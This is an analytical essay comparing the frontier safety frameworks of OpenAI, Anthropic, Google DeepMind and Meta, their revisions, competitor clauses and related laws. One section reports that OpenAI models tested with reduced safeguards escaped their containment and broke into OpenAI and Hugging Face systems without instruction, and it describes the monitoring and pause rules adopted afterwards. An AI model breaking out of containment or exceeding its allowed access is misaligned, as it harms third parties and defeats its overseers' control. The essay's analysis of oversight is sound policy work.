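Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's wording more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which describes how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder. A locked gate refuses entry, for example, while a speed bump only discourages fast driving. The researchers asked which actions OpenAI's policy demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. They also compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from earlier research.

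An analysis of OpenAI's policy found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in a catalogue of AI risks, encourages the company to deploy models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The finding about the chief executive is the most important because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A requirement that looks absolute therefore holds only while leadership agrees with it or the board steps in. The finding about coverage is less damaging, since OpenAI meant the framework for a few extreme dangers and handles many others elsewhere. The point about "Medium" models is partly a dispute over labels. OpenAI had dropped that rating in 2025, saying it played no operational role. The company sets the High threshold where it thinks the risk rises significantly. A model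 just below that threshold may still help an attacker somewhat, but allowing its release is different from encouraging a known danger.

SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, has graded many companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how well the frameworks identify, analyse and treat risks, and how well they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In SaferAI's earlier ratings, published in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%.

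Almost every company lacked a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, a threshold for pausing development, and a systematic way to look for unknown risks. OpenAI is at least a partial exception on pausing, because its Critical threshold comes with an instruction to halt.

These grades measure what the documents say, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework without following it. They are also out of date for Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all published new versions in 2026. Only OpenAI's 2025 text is still in force. Anthropic would probably lose points for dropping its unconditional promise to pause and gain some for its Risk Reports. Meta might do better now that it has published numerical criteria. The low scores are still informative, since even the best framework met only about a third of what the graders expected.

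### What would break each promise

One way to test a promise is to ask what the company would have to do to break it, and who could find out.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the system it built to block dangerous requests. Someone could test this promise by attacking the current and original filters with the same methods and seeing whether the current ones are easier to defeat. Anthropic has already run tests across several generations of its filters, but an outsider would need its help to make the comparison.

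Whether the contractor chats that ran without filters until April 2026 broke Anthropic's promise is open to argument. A filter that is switched off is not robust, so the unfiltered weeks after version 3.0 took effect on 24 February look like a breach. But the same passage lists exemptions for trusted users among Anthropic's protections, and the company could argue that the contractors were trusted users. That argument would be weak if nobody had decided to exempt them.

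OpenAI's strongest instruction is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This was no longer hypothetical by August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and discussed the safeguards the model required.

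Those dates do not show whether OpenAI kept its promise. The company could say that the duty to halt began when it confirmed the rating. A critic could reply that it began on 7 August, because the framework also calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. An outsider would need to know what staff did with the model between that date and the confirmation. The promise also only requires OpenAI to have *specified* the safeguards before it resumes, though another passage requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

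There is some evidence that the rating had practical consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A company would be unlikely to use that much extra computing for appearance alone.

OpenAI has since given outsiders a better chance to see such things for themselves. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors working on site could notice evidence that no public report would contain, though the pilot is not an audit of whether OpenAI followed its framework.

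Google's rule on security is much harder to break. A model past a critical threshold is acceptable if its weights have the recommended security, or if "we otherwise assess" that the security is adequate. Google could give such a model less than the recommended protection and point out that a rival protected a similar model no better, which the framework lists as one reason for finding security adequate. Google would clearly break its rule only if it made no assessment or ignored its own conclusion, and an outsider would struggle to prove either.

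Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models in 2026, according to its change log. The new wording is weaker in one respect. Under the 2025 text, Meta would pause while it investigated, whereas the new table lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". But the explanation below the table is stricter, allowing Meta to continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and put in place safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would break this stricter rule by training a critical model while an assessment was unfinished. An employee with the training records could establish that, but the public could not, and Meta could still quote the table's looser wording in its defence.

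Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" matters less, because under the old text Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The new label describes that rule more accurately, but it also makes release sound like the expected outcome.

### When uncertainty excuses vague wording

The companies reply that nobody knows enough yet to write stricter rules. Google explains that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science".

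As with Google's exploratory wording, this is a good answer for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, and a partial answer to SaferAI's demand for a numerical limit on risk. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million would have no reliable way to calculate whether it had succeeded, so the promise would sound firmer than the present wording without being any easier to check.

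The answer is weaker for a company's own procedures, where some rivals have already written firmer promises. Meta promises its safety reports "in a timely manner", while Anthropic sets deadlines for its own. Anthropic also gives staff more than one person to report a breach to, and promises the board quarterly updates on such reports. Meta already had a whistleblower policy, but in April it was still developing its procedure for reporting breaches of the framework.

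Stelling and colleagues estimated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, 17 percentage points above the highest score any company achieved. This improvement would require no scientific discovery, because at least one company had already put each practice in writing.

OpenAI could also make "sufficiently minimize" easier to check without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is. Before a test, it could publish how many hours skilled attackers will spend trying to break a safeguard and how many successful attacks would block the release. OpenAI could then no longer choose the standard after seeing the result, though passing would not prove the model safe.

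Meta already does something like this for cyberattacks. It first gives a model simple hacking challenges and measures its chance of solving one within ten attempts. If the model stays below 75% in every category, Meta treats the cyber risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and will not deploy the model as planned until harder, more realistic tests are complete. The threshold is fairly cautious because, if attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 13% chance of success on each to reach 75% over ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

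Meta can keep this promise without knowing how dangerous the model is, because uncertainty delays the release. The public could partly check whether Meta keeps it, since Meta also promises to publish its evaluation results. However, the drafting is careless. One line requires the harder tests for models *below* the threshold, which contradicts the surrounding rules.

Precise numbers can still set a low standard. Under Meta's example criteria, a model that reaches certain levels of autonomous ability can pass with a score as low as 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and as high as 50% on another test, Agent Misalignment. If the second score measures how often a model misbehaves, as the test's name suggests, a model could misbehave in half the test cases and still pass. Meta calls these numbers illustrative and says it may revise them, so it could release a model that missed them and deny breaking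 a promise.

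## Is fast-moving technology a reason to let companies write the rules?

The companies usually give the speed of AI as their reason for keeping their promises provisional. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can pass laws.
2. A detailed law would therefore soon be wrong, because it would miss new dangers or demand safeguards that no longer help.
3. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and which safeguards work.
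4. So developers should write the rules and be free to revise them.

Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and promises to update it as the company learns more about AI's abilities and risks. OpenAI writes that it will "continue to use and evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind and Meta make the same case by pointing out that the science of evaluating models is young. These statements support the first three steps and leave the fourth mostly implicit. Altman came close to stating it when he told senators in 2025 that the industry should work out standards first.

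The second step is well supported, at least for technical details. In 2024 Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. A legislature would have even more trouble keeping up than a company's own board. Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice within five months of the February 2026 rewrite, and a statute written with the original definition would probably still have it.

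### Easy to change, but by whom?

Fast-moving technology means that someone must be able to change the rules quickly, but it doesn't follow that this should be the company. A football league, for example, can change its rules every season without letting one of the teams do it.

The third step only partly closes that gap. A developer may well know best whether its filters stop 95% of attacks, but whether 95% is enough depends on how much risk other people should have to bear for the sake of the model's benefits. Those people have at least as good a claim to decide that as the developer, which loses money if 95% is judged too low. Developers' expertise is a strong reason to require evidence from them, but a much weaker reason to let them make the final decision.

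A legislature could instead set the goal and delegate the details to an agency. The law might forbid releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons unless adequate safeguards are in place, and the agency would decide which tests and safeguards are adequate. The agency could then update its standards without a new legislative vote.

The objection to this is practical. Formal rulemaking in the United States often takes more than a year, and an agency that pays government salaries will struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. The agency could partly avoid the first problem by keeping the tests in guidance, which it can change faster than formal rules. To solve the second, it would need good access to the companies' models and staff. These problems make a competent agency hard to build, but the speed of AI doesn't make it impossible.

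Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of this. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI believes public policy "can and should develop openly and repeatedly", with governments adopting agreed safeguards now and strengthening them as AI improves. If governments can do that, fast-moving technology is not a reason to let companies write the rules.

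### How SB 53 and the EU Code allow for revision

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, even to loosen a threshold. The legislature kept control over the law's own definitions. A state department reviews terms such as "frontier developer" every year and recommends changes to lawmakers.

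The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding. A company that signs it must assess at least once a year whether its framework is still adequate and whether staff are following it, and sooner if it has reason to think either is in serious doubt. It must also keep the framework current with the state of the art, log each change and the reasons for it, and give the new text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The Commission can change the computing threshold in the AI Act itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require the full process of passing a new law.

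Both systems therefore let the rules change quickly. In California the company decides on a change, and the public may not find out for a month. In Europe the company drafts the change, but a regulator sees it within days and can ask whether the new rules are good enough. Europe's approach makes better use of the third step of the argument, because the developer contributes its knowledge but isn't the only one judging the rules.

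### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest threshold

The best test of the companies' argument came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model reached the top level of a framework for the first time.

During internal tests of cyber ability, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

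OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber ability High, not Critical, so the framework's instruction to halt development did not apply. The harm also came from the kind of test the framework depends on.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from separate tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. It told the public the next day. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the framework required the slower development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing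 a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already held back general release of its Mythos models for a similar reason, but OpenAI was also slowing development.

By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under new rules OpenAI had written, staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the same statement, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, which it promised to revise.

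OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and that it would release the model soon. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

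OpenAI supported this with its own tests. In one set, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, though OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance. OpenAI later released the model widely as GPT-6 Astra and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

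### A new practice without a new framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company offered some initial guidelines and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include a new version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new framework. On 18 November, another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described how the company protects its models from research to release.

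The case gives some support to the adaptability argument. OpenAI changed its working practices within days, and no legislature would have written a rule about monitoring cyber evaluations in time, since even OpenAI had not seen the need for one. The company had also used the framework in June 2025 to prepare for a new level of ability, announcing additional safeguards and tests as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

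However, OpenAI changed its practice quickly without changing the framework's text. The old definition of Critical still worked well enough for staff to apply it to a model they had not imagined in detail, and the instruction to halt until safeguards were specified did not need updating either. A statute with the same definition and instruction would have left OpenAI just as free to isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring. This suggests that a law can safely fix some of the most important parts of a framework, so long as it leaves engineering choices open.

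OpenAI was free to revise its framework, but it missed its own plan to update it before any model became Critical. It had to work out the safeguards when it already had such a model, and it released that model under a document it had called insufficient. OpenAI has published one revision since December 2023. In the same three years, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union finished both its AI Act and the Code. Those laws contain much less technical detail, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to argue that legislatures were too slow when the company's own framework changed so rarely.

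OpenAI could reply that a rushed rewrite would be worse than a late one, and that its new practices go further than the old text. Both points are reasonable, but a practice described in a blog post is easier to drop than one in the framework. If OpenAI relaxed the 30-minute rule next year, it would not have to record the change in any revision log.

A legal duty to revise, such as the one in the EU Code, might help, but it would presumably apply only to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework.

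### Did the revisions make the frameworks stricter?

The four companies had published thirteen revisions of their frameworks by early December 2026. Anthropic published eight of them, roughly one every four months. In October, Meta named a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework without explanation. Meta's count could be two if that is a new version rather than a new title.

The table sorts the main changes by whether they added to or reduced what the company has to do. A change counts as unclear if its effect depends on staff judgement or if the text supports either reading.

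| | Revisions | Stricter | Looser | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 8 | Threshold for automated AI research (2024); threshold for help to state weapons programmes (2025); regular Risk Reports (February 2026); outside review when the Trust asks for it (April 2026) | Tests every six months instead of three (2024); self-replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically (2024); ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders (2025); no promise to pause whatever rivals do (February 2026); fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports (July 2026) | Reasoned arguments replace fixed tests (2024); new definitions of automated research (2026) |
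| **OpenAI** | 1 | Separate assessment of each safeguard; more attention to misaligned models in internal use | Persuasion and nuclear weapons no longer tracked; outside checks optional; requirements can change if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Release depends on a judgement about safeguards instead of a risk score |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3 | Recommended security for each misuse threshold (February 2025); safety reviews for some internal use (September 2025); earlier thresholds (2026) | Promise to put work on hold weakened, then removed (2025); second misalignment level dropped (2026) | AI research threshold no longer has a number (2025) |
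| **Meta** | 1 | Loss of control added; other companies' models no longer excuse a new danger | None of the main changes | "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations", but the explanation below is stricter |

That makes 11 stricter changes, 10 looser and 5 unclear. Another reader could reasonably divide or classify some of them differently, so the kinds of changes matter more than the near tie. The stricter changes mostly add dangers to study, reports to write or reviews to hold. The looser ones include changes to Anthropic's promise to pause and Google's promise to put work on hold, which were among the few promises that could have stopped a model. The companies have both tightened and loosened their frameworks, but they have been more willing to add work for their safety staff than to keep promises that could halt development.

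Several of the changes that loosened these frameworks had good technical reasons. Anthropic concluded that the self-replication abilities it had first worried about were not dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard because it reasoned that the kind of catastrophe it feared would require many people to have an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. This argument is sensible, but Anthropic adopted it in May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. An outside body might also have accepted the change, and the public would then have had less reason to suspect that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

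The most important loosening had little to do with technology. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared that less careful rivals would overtake it, a situation it said had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause about rivals, which critics attacked when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), rests on a similar worry. Competition may be a good reason to change a rule, but it is a separate reason from the speed of AI research.

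Anthropic's review of its safety policy's first year illustrates the same problem on a smaller scale. After finding several lapses, Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. Any regulator would also have seen the need for better tracking, but might have hesitated to allow more flexibility.

A law could deal with this by treating tightening and loosening differently. A developer that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its rules the same day. Before loosening them, the law could require it to publish the change and its reasons some weeks in advance, so that a regulator or the public has time to object. Anthropic promises to publish every new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than California's 30-day deadline but doesn't guarantee anyone outside the company time to respond.

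## Should a company keep its rules when rivals do not?

Competition gives the companies a separate reason to keep their promises flexible. Suppose a careful developer stops work on a model because its safeguards are not ready. Its rivals carry on, and customers, investors and researchers move to them. One of them soon builds an equally dangerous model with less care. The world is no safer, and the developer that stopped has less money for safety research and less influence on governments.

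When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each company would accept a restriction if the others did, but would lose by accepting it alone.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on facts about rivals, customers and governments that a company can easily assume in its own favour.

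### How the companies write rivals into their rules

OpenAI has the plainest competitor clause, a passage that lets a company change its requirements if rivals do not apply similar ones. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- It must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed in this way.
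- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI also limits any adjustment to the type of capability concerned, so it could not use a rival's weak biological filters to justify weak protection against cyberattacks. These are real constraints, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

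A less conspicuous passage in the same framework may matter more, because it could let a rival's carelessness influence an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgement. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, its considerations include the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect similar models. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step.

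Google DeepMind set no such conditions in February 2025, but it called its security levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. It said it might lower a recommendation for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not caused severe harm. It also wrote that the whole field must adopt the recommended security for AI that can fully automate AI research.

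Under Meta's 2025 definition of risk, a rival's release could similarly lower Meta's requirements. The change would have been automatic, whereas OpenAI at least promised to announce such a change. Meta largely corrected the definition in April 2026.

### Anthropic reverses its starting point

Anthropic's policy contained an exception based on rivals' conduct from the beginning, and GovAI traces how Anthropic widened it. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 a footnote extended it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

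Before 2026, then, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. Since February it has started from a lower standard, its own plan, and promises to do more only in certain circumstances. An appendix to the current policy lists three:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
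| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely case, a close race in which most developers are careful and one is not. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and it could not say that *every* competitor had contained the risk, so neither promise to delay would apply. Even when Anthropic is ahead, each month of delay reduces the lead on which the promise depends.

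Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause. Critics cannot enforce the statement, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to claim later that its policy required it to continue.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

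Karnofsky defends Anthropic by arguing that it could always revise the policy and had said in writing that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that the policy still gave the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

He is right about the text. But Anthropic called the policy a public commitment in its opening lines and put the exception in a footnote. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* called the old pledge "a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers". A company that gains customers' trust with a firm-sounding promise cannot fairly expect them to have relied on the footnote. Anthropic also did not use the exception, since it changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen. It had the right to change the policy, but it disappointed an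 expectation it had encouraged.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to Time, saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

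Engadget was more suspicious. On the day of the announcement, news broke that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was threatening Anthropic with penalties unless it gave the military unrestricted access to Claude. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The military dispute probably did not cause the change, because it concerned mass surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement, which the scaling policy does not cover, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Commercial motives are harder to rule out, because a company would want to drop the promise whether it was worried about its rivals' safety or its own revenue.

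GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it became more favourable. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, partly because the old policy rewarded Anthropic for finding that its models had not reached a threshold. Staff are under pressure not to conclude that a model is dangerous if that conclusion would stop the company's work.

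That is a good reason to distrust the old promise, but it does not justify replacing it with so little. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could keep either promise without giving up much, whatever its rivals did.

### Safeguards beyond any one company

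Anthropic also argues that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards even if it spent all it could. Its example is SL5, RAND's highest security level, which RAND thinks would probably require government help. Anthropic has also moved SL4, the level below, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind's appeal to the whole field was also about SL4.

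One company's security also achieves less when others have equally capable models, because a foreign intelligence service can steal from whichever developer protects its model worst. If three companies have similar models and only one reaches SL4, the service will try the other two.

Cooperation could make security easier as well as spreading the burden. Anthropic notes that if developers all followed a credible safety regime, they would not need to protect their model weights from one another and could concentrate on attackers outside the regime.

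A company that cannot protect a model can still decide not to train it, and needs no help from an intelligence agency to do that. RAND's judgement therefore shows only that Anthropic's old promise could have required a very long pause, which Karnofsky thought might last years. Whether such a pause would be worthwhile depends on what everyone else would do during it.

### A pause with two developers

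An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. A careful developer and a less careful rival each serve half the users of advanced AI. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 4% if everyone used the careful developer's models and 8% if everyone used the rival's. Since each has half the users, the careful developer contributes 2 percentage points and the rival 4, for a total of about 6%.

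The careful developer now withdraws its models for a year while it works on safeguards.

| | Careful developer | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pause, and none of its users switch | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pause, and half of them switch | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause, and all of them switch | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The pause raises the risk if more than half of the users switch to the rival, and lowers it if fewer do. This break-even share is the careful developer's risk divided by the rival's, here 4% ÷ 8%, or one half. If the careful developer's risk were 2%, the pause would raise the risk once more than a quarter of its users switched. If the two developers were equally risky, the pause would not raise the risk even if every user switched.

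This argument against pausing therefore holds only for a company that is safer than its rivals. Most developers presumably believe that they are, but if two developers each believe they are safer than the other, at most one of them is right.

Even if nobody switches, the rival might attract the other company's researchers and investors and build a more dangerous model sooner. If that raised its contribution to the total risk from 4 points to 6, the pause would not reduce the total. But the rival might also spend longer on testing if nobody were close behind it. If that lowered its contribution to 3, the pause would halve the total risk.

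The answer also depends on the kind of danger. If one company refuses to help a would-be attacker, the attacker can try another, which is a serious problem for safeguards against misuse. Competitors' rules matter less for accidents inside a laboratory. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI could have prevented that harm by not running the test, whatever its competitors were doing.

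The result can change over time. Suppose all the users switch during the pause but return afterwards to models that are now half as risky. The total is 8 points in the first year and 5 in each later year, compared with 6 a year without a pause. The pause has done net harm after two years (13 points against 12), breaks even after three, and does net good from the fourth. If the users never return, the total stays at 8 a year and the net harm grows every year.

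A government could change it sooner. Suppose a law required both companies to halve their original risk from the second year. The careful developer has already done so during its pause, so only the rival has to cut its risk, and the second year's total falls from 5 to 3. If the pause has a probability *p* of producing this law, which would not pass without the pause, the expected total over two years is 13 − 2*p*. This is below 12 only if *p* is greater than 50%.

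But Anthropic says it needs to stay at the frontier partly to keep its influence. If a developer that carries on has a 20% chance of getting the same law passed, its expected total falls to 11.4, and the pause does better only if it has more than an 80% chance of getting the law passed. If carrying on achieves nothing politically and the rival attracts few of the users, the pause does much better. Anthropic's argument is therefore logically sound, but its conclusion depends on quantities that the company has not estimated in its policy.

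### Would anyone follow?

Karnofsky expects that pausing in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He doubts that test results as ambiguous as Anthropic's would persuade a government. He also thinks a company is more credible proposing a slowdown when it is winning. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances but objects to promising one in advance.

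GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. It argues that a Risk Report calling the danger unacceptable while defending a release would not get the same reaction. This seems right, because a company loses sales when it pauses but loses little by publishing a worrying report. But a pause still needs evidence to support it, and Karnofsky's doubts about that evidence are reasonable.

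*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay on 30 November. A simple version of the argument predicts that investors would react the opposite way. This is a limited test, since they may have been pleased for other reasons, for instance because the delay suggested that the next model was very capable, or because they feared an expensive accident. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, so the company had a reputation to repair.

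OpenAI's experience in August supports the same conclusion. It stopped its largest training run for part of the month and still released what it called its most capable model. Both companies could evidently stop something for a few weeks without serious harm. Neither case is much evidence about a pause of a year or more, which Anthropic's old promise might have required.

Little evidence so far suggests that one company's restraint makes others stop. Altman proposed joint limits in the same month as Anthropic's delay, but OpenAI had already said in September that voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic was willing to delay a release on its own, but CyberScoop reports that it urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training, a more expensive restriction. This fits Kaplan's position in February, which was about training.

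### Do competitor clauses start a race to the bottom?

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. According to Fortune, those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. The critics worry that such clauses invite a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

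Anthropic's change strengthened that worry. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI fears that some will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it. Engadget reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits gradually accepts more danger. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack robust commitments against releasing models they themselves judge highly dangerous. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, whose framework requires sufficient safeguards before such a release, but the clause and the leadership's power to overrule its advisers make that requirement less robust than it looks.

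OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic hopes that its promise to match careful competitors will have the same effect, and its promise to adopt better safeguards at similar cost could push standards up. Karnofsky adds that abandoning the pause after a model had crossed a threshold would have set a worse example than openly changing the policy beforehand.

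OpenAI's reply works if companies can see one another's safeguards accurately. Suppose two developers both block 95% of attacks, and both follow OpenAI's rule of staying above the other. Neither has an excuse to lower its safeguards. They would do so only if a third company with no such rule lowered its own first, and even then they would stop just above that company's level.

Suppose each developer underestimates the other's safeguards by five points. The first thinks its rival blocks 90% and lowers its own figure to 91%. The second estimates that 91% as 86% and drops to 87%. Each still believes it is the more careful company, and each can repeat the step. To prevent this, OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation and promises to share information that supports its claim to be more protective. But a developer rarely has full access to a competitor's filters, test results or security arrangements,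 and it benefits from a low estimate. The clause would be considerably safer if someone with access to both companies had to confirm the comparison before either lowered its safeguards.

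## Are the frameworks a model for law or a way to avoid it?

If one law bound every frontier developer, none of them would need a competitor clause. Anthropic has said since 2023 that its framework should help governments write such a law. That November, Amodei told the Bletchley summit that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's text, which he called a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. Under his proposal, companies would try out their rules and learn which worked, and governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight.

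Trying out commitments in company frameworks before writing them into law is sensible. Nobody had much experience with if-then commitments for AI in 2023, and a legislature that wrote them from scratch might have required tests that don't work. The law can then bind developers that would never volunteer, which a company can't do. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei still wanted both voluntary steps by companies and government rules that bind everyone.

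The other three companies have made weaker versions of the claim. In a letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its voluntary commitments to the White House were a valuable way to "standardize and formalize safety efforts" across the industry. A year later, Altman wanted the industry to work out standards that a government body could adopt. Google DeepMind invited governments to help it agree on standards but did not say that these should become law. Meta's aim in 2025 was more modest still. It hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on evaluating models.

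A company's lobbying is better evidence than its announcements of whether it treats its framework as a model for law or a way to avoid it. If a bill asks for roughly what the framework already promises, a company that sees the framework as a model should welcome the bill, because it would require little new from the company and would bind its rivals, while a company that uses its framework to avoid legislation should oppose it.

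### What the laws took from the frameworks

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks had helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington research institute CSIS compares nine bills, codes and proposals, largely supports this. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Anthropic's 2023 policy already covered all four.

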